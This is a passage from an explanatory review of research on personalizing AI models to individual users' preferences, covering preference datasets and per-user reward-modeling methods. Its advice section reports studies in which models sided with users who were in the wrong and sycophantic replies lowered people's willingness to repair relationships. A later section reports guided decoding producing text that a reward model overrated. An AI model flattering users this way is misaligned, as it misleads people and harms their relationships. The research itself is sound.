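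However, the measure of quality was weak. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades matched those of human graders only about as well as the human graders' grades matched one another, which was not very well. Such noise can hide a real connection. Expectations, confidence and opinions were all self-reported, so a good mood could have raised all three. The analysis was also limited to changes in opinion, so it doesn't show that people's ratings are entirely unrelated to quality.

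The effect of the descriptions is better established because the researchers assigned them at random. If two people rate the same model differently because they read different advertisements, a per-user preference model could wrongly register a lasting difference in taste. But each participant used only one model, so the experiment did not test whether people pick the model that helps them.

Asking users to describe their preferences doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, 50 people compared pairs of invented work emails, 750 pairs in total, and chose which email they would rather have AI help with. Urgency came up in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections afterwards. A simple rule based on what participants had ranked as important correctly predicted 57.7% of their choices. Giving every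 feature equal weight worked slightly better, at 58.9%, and weights based on their actual choices reached 61.3%.

This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally (average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, where 1 is the most important), but the researchers' rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. The best rule also had an advantage because its weights were derived from the participants' own choices. Since nobody wrote any of the emails, the study measured which help people wanted, not which help would have benefited them.

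### Advice and emotional support

Personal advice can feel good or bad immediately, but its results take longer to appear than the answer to a maths problem and often depend on other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI sides with users in their conflicts. The work later appeared in *Science* (HealthDay, *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?*, 2026).

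The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

Two experiments with 1,604 people followed. In one, 804 people read about a conflict of this kind, imagined that it was theirs, and then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The researchers asked both groups how right they felt they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

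| Effect of the sycophantic AI (7-point scales) | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

This looks like a misjudgement that users share. Differences in personality, background and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effects, and a per-user model trained on these ratings would learn to side with nearly everyone. The evidence for shared misjudgement is strongest in the imagined conflicts, where the forum's verdict gives some independent standard. Nobody judged who was right in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues measured people's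 intentions immediately after the conversation, not what they did later. Each person saw only one kind of AI, so the experiments compare average reactions and do not test individual picks.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 people, chosen to represent the UK population, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers contacted the participants again two weeks later. By then, 75% said they had followed the advice, and the figure was 60% even for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

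Acting on advice takes more commitment than rating it highly, yet *People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports that the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. People's willingness to follow the advice was therefore a poor sign that it would make them feel better. The advice may have helped in narrower ways, since useful advice about a job application, for instance, need not change someone's general well-being. The trial also doesn't show whether people can choose between good and bad advice.

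In the longest of these experiments, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the AI friendlier and more personal by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal calculations, or colder and more formal by subtracting it. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

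On 100-point scales, people found the friendlier versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones. They liked a moderately friendly version best, more than the most intensely friendly one. The engagement gap shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth. Still, people with the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended and wanted future AI companionship more. After a month, their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people with the colder versions.

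The topic of conversation had a similar effect. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics. Personal conversations were more appealing at first, but over the month people rated them 4.3 points less helpful, and the people who had them ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

Developers usually collect preferences after a single conversation, which is when the friendly versions had their largest advantage. Most users made the same kind of mistake, liking these versions more at first than they would later. But when asked how helpful the AI was, they rated the friendlier and colder versions almost the same, with a difference of 0.2 points, so they did not mistake friendliness for usefulness. Some of the gap between preference and helpfulness may therefore come from asking people which output they like instead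 of which one helps.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted the trial's individual participants by changes in how much they liked the AI and how attached they were to it, measured by how sad they felt when conversations ended. Both increased for 45% of participants and decreased for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without becoming more attached, and 23% became more attached while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. About one more person fell into this last group for every 23 who had a friendlier version instead of a colder one.

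Users may therefore differ in how the same AI affects them over time, and these differences cannot be predicted from their first ratings. But everyone had to fall into one of the four groups, so small random changes would put some people in each, and the 23% is not a count of people who became dependent.

Some participants, again chosen at random, had an AI that could remember their previous conversations. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among people whose AI had no memory. But they did not find it more engaging, likeable or helpful, and their well-being was no better. The AI could recall what they had said, but nobody had trained it on which replies they preferred.

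## Surveys and preference datasets: how much users differ

Planorama's users often picked different plans, but their picks had little to do with which plan worked for them. Many preference datasets can't show whether the same people keep disagreeing, because they record which answer was chosen but not who chose it. Two large datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, do record who chose, so researchers can use them to measure how much users' choices differ.

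### What PRISM collected

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants included a sample of 300 people from the UK and another of 300 from the US, each matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

Each person filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then had about six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something connected to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models from a pool of 21 replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. They then continued with the model they had rated highest,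 rating two more of its replies at each turn.

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies, each linked to the profile of the person who rated it. Participants chose their own topics, so one person might have rated replies about abortion while another rated replies to a recipe request. The researchers also steered two-thirds of the conversations towards values and controversies because they expected more disagreement there. PRISM therefore probably overstates how much people disagree in everyday use.

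### Agreement on accuracy, disagreement on values

In the survey, people rated how important various qualities of an AI were to them, from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, good writing and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the user's own values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Most people want accurate answers, but they disagree about whether an AI should share their values. A per-user model that matched everyone's values would do so even for users who said they didn't particularly want that.

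Kirk and colleagues found that people's ratings differed even when they asked nearly the same question. In one example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. This example is only suggestive because the interface picked models at random, so the 14 people saw different replies.

The models' rankings also depended on the topic and on where people came from. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while the reverse was true of Claude 2. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among Africans. But rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people were very noisy among the top ten models, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance.

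The researchers also estimated that people in the US sample would choose the most popular model 45% of the time when it was offered alongside three others picked at random. They concluded from this that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone.

That figure could also arise if everyone had the same tastes but chose with some randomness. If the best model scored 0.9 points higher than each of its three rivals on the Bradley-Terry scale, it would win 71% of its one-to-one comparisons, but people would choose it from all four only 45% of the time.

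### The same answers in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of topics by showing people the same prompts and answers. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother, and chose among four answers to each.

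One of the four was the default answer from Llama 3.3, a model made by Meta, where most of the researchers work. The same model had also written the other three, which the researchers selected by hand because they expressed different values. Most sets varied along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs:

- Traditional values emphasise religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice.
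- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise personal autonomy, diversity and a say in political decisions.

Each set had one answer from each end of a dimension and one balanced answer. The researchers scored picks as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, the averages centred on the balanced position but spread widely to both sides. The results were similar across countries, so a user's country would reveal little about which values they prefer in answers to everyday questions.

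Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify their answers. In English, the models almost always leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The researchers concluded that the models left a large part of the population unrepresented.

The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. The main analysis excluded every case in which someone picked the default Llama answer, and people often did so:

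| Country | Picks of the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Random picking would give 25%. The researchers had a good reason to exclude these picks, since the default answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values and so gave people two chances to choose that end of the scale. But the excluded picks also show considerable agreement. Americans chose the default answer more often than the three values-based answers combined.

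The exclusion also left few picks to measure each person's values with. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, roughly seven for each. An American who picked the default answer 61% of the time would have about three picks left per dimension. Someone who made those picks at random would get an average other than 0.5 about 74% of the time. So some of the spread between people probably comes from having so few picks, though the survey still shows that every type of answer appeals to someone.

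### Why similar answers hide differences

People can reveal a difference in taste only if the answers they see differ in that respect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the available answers are secular, the two groups' choices may look identical.

Developers usually produce the options by sampling, or running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. The resulting replies differ more in wording than in the values they express. When the researchers sampled four GPT-4o replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

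Across the models, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one with survival values. If a model gives a traditional answer on 4% of its runs, the chance of at least one in four runs is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%, and it would take about 23 runs to raise that chance to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by asking a single model to write all four together and make them "represent diverse values." Coverage of survival values rose to 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction did not mention traditional or survival values, so the models could already express them but rarely did by default.

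To see whether the added variety helped training, the researchers generated answers to PRISM prompts in three ways. A GPT-4o judge then picked the answers that best expressed a particular value, and they trained Llama models on its picks. The table shows how often a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimization expressed the intended value better than the original model, according to the judge. A result of 50% means no improvement.

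| Source of the answers | Secular-rational | Traditional | Self-expression | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled | 53% | 49% | 68% | 51% |
| 21 models, sampled | 53% | 56% | 63% | 62% |
| One model, asked for diverse values | 70% | 81% | 96% | 81% |

Sampling answers from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for diverse answers, because the 21 models' answers tended to reflect the same values. So older datasets may show few differences between users because the answers in them were too similar.

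The experiment doesn't show how easily a model could learn real people's preferences, because GPT-4o both made the picks and judged the results, and it probably applied each value more consistently than people would. Deliberately varied answers can also exaggerate how much differences between users matter in practice. A user who would choose a religious reply over a secular one may have no strong preference between two replies that an assistant would normally produce.

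### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators were told to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. They chose among one default answer and three varied ones for the opening prompt, and among four varied ones in later turns.

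The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how people disagree about the same answers on the same topic. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

The annotators were less representative than the people in the YouGov survey. Zhang and colleagues selected 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the targets for each country, but they could not balance education, partly because everyone had to know some English.

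Recruitment can also create apparent differences between groups. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained pooled reward models on PRISM and on English data from Community Alignment, then examined what predicted how well the models handled each comparison. In PRISM, users' characteristics had only a modest effect, and the strongest predictor was which language model had written the answers.

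In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people who had no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined about five months after the first round of recruitment, in a second round that Zhang and colleagues added to reach underrepresented groups. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain the result. The cause might be that education shapes preferences, or it might be something else about the second round.

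### Which differences last?

A single choice from each user is not enough to show how much users differ. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers need repeated observations to distinguish disagreement between people from changes in one person's choices.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants in September 2025, mainly for blind comparisons of models. The researchers also showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used AI every day had risen from 5% to 32%. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%.

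This suggests that people's general wishes last, but the test is an easy one. People tend to agree with their own words, and in many of the original statements they had asked for things that almost anyone would still want, such as factual accuracy. When the researchers let people edit their statements, 47% did. The researchers considered the average edit small, but it changed 121 characters, about the length of a sentence.

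Specific choices were less stable. In each round of the follow-up, participants talked to four models, scored each from 0 to 100 and ranked them. The model with the highest score was also ranked first in 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Excluding ties, about 78% of pairs of models were in the same order by score and by rank.

Some of these reversals probably involved models that the person liked almost equally. But two users with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would still name different favourites about 31% of the time, so only disagreement beyond that level is evidence that users' tastes differ. The true noise may be higher, because participants made both judgements in the same session and could remember the first.

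People's behaviour matched their judgements even less. The model they wrote to first, or most, was the one they said they preferred in only about 30–39% of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Excluding these raters should have had less effect on the averages if their inconsistency were only random noise around shared opinions. They may also hold different opinions, in which case excluding them removes some real disagreement along with the noise.

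### How the question changes the answer

What people say they want in general differs from the reasons they give for choosing a particular output. In PRISM, the importance participants gave in the survey to qualities such as creativity was only weakly related to the reasons they gave for their choices in conversations.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) found a similar contrast by counting keywords. Words related to tone appeared in 25.5% of the PRISM survey responses, but in only 3.6% of the reasons annotators gave for specific choices in another dataset, HelpSteer2. For fairness, the figures were 11.5% and 0.7%. These were different people doing different tasks, so asking about general wishes rather than specific choices may not explain the whole contrast. Still, a profile based on someone's general wishes could give tone and fairness far more weight than the person gives them when choosing an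 answer.

The setting also affects how much people seem to like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how strongly answers endorsed users' claims in three datasets:

- In HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic created, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request.
- In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted between models.
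- In Community Alignment, annotators followed their personal opinions.

The researchers found that the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The gap between the two shares of comparisons was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered wrong, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a slight preference for less agreeable answers.

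The datasets differ in their annotators, answers and instructions, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues cannot tell which of these matters most. The preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena looks like a shared misjudgement, at least where the user is wrong. But its strength varies, and a per-user model trained on one site's votes could record an effect of the site as a lasting trait of the user.

### Different choices and different needs

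These datasets show that people choose differently, especially when answers express different values, but not that different answers help different people, because nobody recorded what happened when people used the answers. Participants in the YouGov survey did not write the prompts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have chosen differently if the questions had been their own. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts but rated the replies immediately. In the original PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues warn that people may prefer things that are against their interests because they are short-sighted or lack information.

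Most people in PRISM wanted accurate answers, so differences in goals probably don't explain why users pick inaccurate ones. The case for personalisation is stronger where answers express values, since a religious person who chooses religious words of comfort probably knows what will comfort them. But the same person might prefer traditional advice on overcoming stage fright, and that preference doesn't show that the advice would make them a better speaker.

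## How per-user preference models are built

Datasets such as PRISM record who made each choice, so developers could in principle train a separate assistant for every person. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, consider this impractical because no single user supplies enough data and developers cannot store a separate copy of the model, or even a small set of adjustments to it, for each user.

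Per-user methods combine a large shared part, learned from everyone's choices, with a personal part that can be as small as ten numbers. The shared part captures how users' tastes can differ, so a new user only has to supply enough information to fill in the personal part. This works only if users are somewhat alike, and each design makes its own assumption about how they are alike.

### Vectors that stand for a user

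Personalised RLHF, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, is one of the two methods from 2024 that later work most often builds on. A language model converts each piece of a prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Personalised RLHF places a few extra vectors, which don't correspond to any words, ahead of the prompt. Training adjusts these extra vectors until they steer the assistant towards outputs that a particular user picks.

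In the version that suits large numbers of users, user i's vectors are a weighted mix:

e_i = w_i1 · V_1 + w_i2 · V_2 + … + w_iK · V_K

All users share the K blocks of vectors, V_1 to V_K, and each user has their own K weights. This assumes that everyone's preferences are mixtures of the same K components, and it greatly reduces memory use. Suppose each user needs ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common size for a model with eight billion parameters. Separate vectors for PRISM's 1,500 participants would take about 61 million numbers. With ten shared blocks, the total falls to about 425,000, including ten weights for each participant.

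The training procedure, called P-DPO, extends direct preference optimization. For each recorded choice, it calculates a margin:

M(u) = β × [log(π(chosen | u) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected | u) / π₀(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the assistant generates an output when user u's vectors are in place, π₀ is the same probability for the assistant's starting version, and β controls how far the assistant moves from that version. The margin is positive if training has raised the chosen output's probability relative to the rejected one's. P-DPO then minimises

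−α · log σ(M(u)) − (1 − α) · log σ(M(0))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, and M(0) is the margin with a generic set of vectors in place of the user's own. Each choice therefore trains both the vectors of the person who made it and the generic ones, and α sets the balance.

New users get the generic vectors, which make the assistant behave much like a pooled model. If they have written something about themselves, the assistant reads that too. To get vectors of their own, they must make some choices, and developers must then run more training. Once the vectors are trained, the method adds little computation, because the assistant processes only about ten extra vectors per prompt.

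Li and colleagues trained the method on PRISM and had GPT-4o play the participants. P-DPO's outputs won 62–66% of comparisons with those of an assistant trained by ordinary direct preference optimization, although both assistants could read what participants had written about themselves. The test covered only 76 outputs and counted ties as wins for both sides. Half of the 20 participants were new to the P-DPO assistant, which had only generic vectors for them, so any advantage it had with those ten must have come from something other than learning their individual choices. Kirk and colleagues later trained P-DPO on PRISM for a trial with the participants themselves.

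They also point out that pooled training can accidentally personalise responses a little, because what people ask partly reveals who they are. If people who ask for Bible verses tend to like a warm tone, a pooled model can learn to answer such requests warmly without being given the user's identity.

### Inferring a user from a few choices

The other influential method from 2024 avoids retraining when someone new arrives. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each user by a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that a network called an encoder infers from a few of the user's choices. The reward model then takes z into account:

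P(user picks A over B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Select a user and take several of their choices.
2. Feed these to the encoder, which produces a bell curve of plausible values for z, and draw one value from it.
3. Use that value to predict another choice by the same user.
4. Adjust the encoder and the reward model to make the user's actual choice more probable, with a penalty that grows as the bell curve moves away from a standard one.

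The quantity to maximise is

average log P(actual choice | z) − D(encoder's curve for z, standard curve)

where D measures how much the two curves differ. The penalty keeps the encoder from drawing strong conclusions from weak evidence. A user whose choices reveal little gets a z close to the standard curve and so receives roughly average treatment.

A new user answers between two and eight comparison questions, and the encoder estimates their preferences from the answers. Choosing the questions well helps, because a question that everyone answers the same way gives no information about the person. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance.

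Poddar and colleagues also found that the learned scores could span a much wider range for one user than for another, which made it hard to train one system for all users. They replaced each score with the output's Borda count for that user, which is always between 0 and 1.

Their language experiments used two or four constructed users. In one, the first user always preferred the more helpful answer and the second the more honest one, according to ratings in an existing dataset. The researchers removed pairs on which the users agreed, so a pooled model could do little better than chance. It predicted 50% of choices correctly, compared with 75% for their method. With four users, the figures were 53% and 61%. The method can therefore distinguish a few sharply different types of user, which is much easier than distinguishing a real person from thousands of others.

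### A few shared directions with personal weights

If users disagree in only a few ways, a model can score outputs on the same few features for everyone and weight the scores differently for each user. Kang's theorem about when borrowing from other users works assumes rewards of this form.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) estimate a new user's weights from ten responses from that user. As Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, the method, PReF, starts from a table with a row for each pair of outputs and a column for each user. It looks for a few patterns that account for most of the entries, much as film recommendation systems do with viewers' ratings. If each response is a choice between two outputs, ten responses can form only 1,024 combinations, so the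 shared scores must already have narrowed down how users can differ for the method to work.

In a test, people preferred PReF's outputs to GPT-4o's default responses in 67% of comparisons. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the personal weights, because a change that everyone likes would also beat the default.

LoRe (Low-Rank Reward Modeling) is a similar method from 2025. As Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, LoRe uses an existing reward model to turn each output into a vector, then learns a few directions in the space of these vectors. Each user's weights on these directions can't be negative and must add up to 1.

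That rule is a problem when users have opposite tastes. Suppose the only direction is level of detail, and output A scores 3 while output B scores 1. A reader who likes detail needs a weight of +1, which gives a score difference of +2 and an 88% chance of picking A. A reader who likes brevity needs a weight of −1, which gives a difference of −2 and a 12% chance of picking A.

| Reader | Actual chance of picking A | Prediction if weights can be negative | Best prediction if they cannot |
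|---|---|---|---|
| Likes detail | 88% | 88% (weight +1) | 88% (weight 1) |
| Likes brevity | 12% | 12% (weight −1) | 50% (weight 0) |

With only one direction, LoRe does even worse than the last column. Each reader's weights must add up to 1, so a single weight has to be 1, and both readers get a prediction of 88%. To represent opposite tastes, LoRe needs a second direction that points the opposite way, towards brevity. The first reader can then put all their weight on detail and the second all theirs on brevity.

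Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this with invented users who often wanted opposite things. LoRe predicted 51% of choices correctly with one direction, no better than chance, and 89% with two. Their own method, which allows negative weights, reached 89% with one direction. They also report that a bug had affected LoRe's published accuracy figures.

Their method splits each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation from it. New users start with a deviation of zero, and the researchers tried estimating it from 5, 10, 25 and 50 choices. Setting all the deviations to zero produces a pooled model, so comparing it with the personalized version shows how much the personal part contributes.

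The directions these methods learn rarely have a clear meaning such as "detail". Mixing the directions together and adjusting every user's weights to compensate leaves all the scores unchanged, so a high weight on one direction is poor evidence that a user has a particular trait.

Some test populations favour these methods by design. Zollo and colleagues simulate users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions for each user, so a few shared scores with personal weights describe every user perfectly. As in LoRe, the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers don't claim that their simulated users closely match human behaviour, and nobody knows whether real users' tastes can be described this way.

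### Groups and mixtures of users

Another way to cope with scarce data is to assume that users fall into groups, so that each person's choices help the model serve everyone like them. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, PAL, which combines an ideal-point model with a mixture. In an ideal-point model, every user and output has a position in the same space, and users prefer the outputs closest to them. The mixture builds each user's position from a few positions that many users share.

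Ideal points can represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. Suppose a user prefers a 200-word answer to both a 50-word one and an 800-word one. A model with a single weight on length would rank either the shortest or the longest answer first, while a model with an ideal point at 200 words would rank the 200-word answer first.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change the reinforcement-learning stage instead. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates a batch of outputs for one prompt and gives each an advantage:

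advantage = (reward − batch average) / batch standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The Apple researchers calculate the advantage using the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for the user's group, instead of those of the batch. Suppose outputs for people who want highly technical answers average a reward of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new batch earns 0.45, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.55. The standard formula gives the weakest output an advantage of −1.4 because the rest of the batch scored higher, while the new formula gives it +1.5 because 0.45 is well above the group's average.

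This changes how strongly each group's examples affect training, but it doesn't make the rewards more accurate. The method assumes that the groups are real, that their typical rewards differ, and that developers know each person's group during training. A new user only needs to supply enough information for developers to assign them to a group.

In a test with film-viewing histories, the method correctly picked the next film from four candidates 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for standard GRPO. Other tests rewarded similarity to real book reviews and to descriptions of music tracks. For the book reviews, the researchers grouped people by the star rating they had given, which reflects their opinion of one book more than their lasting tastes. None of the tests used people's choices between an assistant's answers.

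### Profiles and past choices in the prompt

The simplest design describes the user in the prompt and relies on what the language model has already learned about people, so it needs no training for individual users. Kirk and colleagues prepared two kinds of description for their trial. One contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. The other was a short profile that GPT-4o generated from the same facts plus the person's stated preferences, past conversations and choices.

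Prompting can start with a single sentence about a new user, and developers can correct the description by editing it. But the assistant has to process the description with every request. In PRISM-X, prompting used 38 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as the P-DPO assistant.

Developers can also train a model to make better use of such descriptions. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, built AlignX, a dataset of 1.3 million examples, most of them from Reddit. Each example describes a user through up to 16 of their posts, up to 16 of their past choices, a written profile, or a combination of these. They trained one model to answer directly from this description, and another to first infer whether the user wants more or less of each of 90 qualities, such as agreeableness. People can inspect and change the second model's inferences.

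AlignX assembled each of its users from different people's posts, keeping only combinations that pointed to the same preferences. A language model wrote the users' profiles after comparing the preferred reply with the rejected one, so a profile can nearly reveal which reply was preferred. Real people are less consistent, and their age and job are much weaker predictors of which reply they will pick.

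The prompt can contain the user's past choices themselves instead of a summary of them. Sun and colleagues analysed a simple case of this, a network that compares a new pair of outputs with each pair the user has already judged. It predicts the new choice by a vote in which similar pairs count more. If a user has usually picked the more formal output, the network predicts that they will do so again. Large language models can use past choices more flexibly, but they also need choices that are relevant to the new request.

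The designs place their costs at different points:

| Design | What a new user supplies | What developers store for each user | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User vectors (P-DPO) | Nothing for generic vectors; choices and more training for their own | K weights, or a full set of vectors | About ten extra input vectors |
| Hidden variable | 2–8 choices in the original tests | A short list of numbers | Depends on how the reward model steers the assistant |
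| Shared directions | 5–50 choices in published tests | One weight per direction | Depends on how the reward model steers the assistant |
| Groups | Enough information to assign them to a group | A group label | Little beyond reading the label |
| Profile or past choices in the prompt | Anything from one sentence to many choices | Text | A longer prompt |

### From a reward model to an assistant's answers

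A reward model scores outputs but doesn't write them, so a personal reward model helps only if its scores change what the assistant writes. P-DPO trains the assistant directly instead of using a separate reward model. For methods that do use one, developers could run reinforcement learning separately for each user, but Rezk and colleagues argue that this takes far too much computing power when there are many users. Developers could also generate several complete answers and keep the one with the highest score, but this is slow.

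Guided decoding uses the reward model while the assistant is writing. At each step, the language model proposes several possible next tokens, and the system chooses the one with the highest value of

log(probability of the token) + λ × (personal reward for the text so far, including the token)

The number λ sets how much weight the user's preferences get relative to fluent, likely text. Suppose an assistant is about to greet someone informal. The language model gives "Hello" a probability of 60% and "Hey" 20%, and the personal reward is 0.1 for "Hello" and 0.9 for "Hey". With λ = 1, the totals (natural log of the probability plus λ times the reward) are −0.41 for "Hello" and −0.71 for "Hey", so the assistant writes "Hello". With λ = 2, they are −0.31 and 0.19, so it writes "Hey".

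The reward model ranked "Hey" first both times, but this changed the greeting only once. Held-out accuracy depends only on which output gets the higher score, but the generated text also depends on how much higher it is. Guided decoding also requires scores for unfinished sentences, while people usually compare complete answers.

Rezk and colleagues tested whether per-user models that predict preferences accurately also work well in guided decoding. They trained models by several methods, including LoRe, PReF and variational preference learning, and measured each model's held-out accuracy. Then they checked how often the combined formula for guided decoding scored the user's preferred output above the rejected one. On a dataset of summaries, a simple method with a small network for each user had a held-out accuracy of 77%, but its combined scores were right only 50–55% of the time, compared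 with 62–65% for the language model alone. LoRe's accuracy fell only slightly, from 83% to 81%.

A method's held-out accuracy was only weakly related to how well it guided an assistant. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.08 and 0.31 for the summaries and between 0.17 and 0.29 for PRISM. So the method with the best held-out accuracy could easily have been a poor one for guiding an assistant.

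A correct combined score doesn't guarantee a good new answer, so the researchers examined the answers themselves. They had models write titles for scientists' abstracts and measured how many words these titles shared with the scientists' own. The table shows the results for the largest language model, which has seven billion parameters.

| Method | Held-out accuracy | Word overlap with the real title (0–100) |
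|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A gap of about 20 points in held-out accuracy made almost no difference to the quality of the titles, yet two models with the same accuracy produced titles of different quality. However, the result for the alternating version of LoRe varied widely between training runs. The pooled model and ordinary LoRe may have scored almost the same because λ was too small for either reward model to change much of the wording, in which case their results might have differed at a higher setting.

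The alternating version of LoRe improved 96% of titles according to the reward model that guided them, but on average the titles shared fewer words with the real ones. Guided decoding had produced wording that the reward model scored too highly. Scoring the titles with that same model would have hidden the problem.

Putting past examples in the prompt worked best with the two larger language models (three and seven billion parameters). With the smallest (half a billion), it did slightly worse than no guidance. That fits the idea that prompting depends on the language model's ability to identify what a user's past choices have in common.

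The titles are a limited test of personal taste. The rejected title in each pair came from a paper on a similar subject, so a reward model could often identify the real one by how well it fitted the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. Scientists may also prefer a generated title to their own. The study does show that developers need to test the assistant's answers as well as the reward model's predictions. But it focused on guided decoding with fairly small models, so it doesn't rule out using better reward models to train an assistant.

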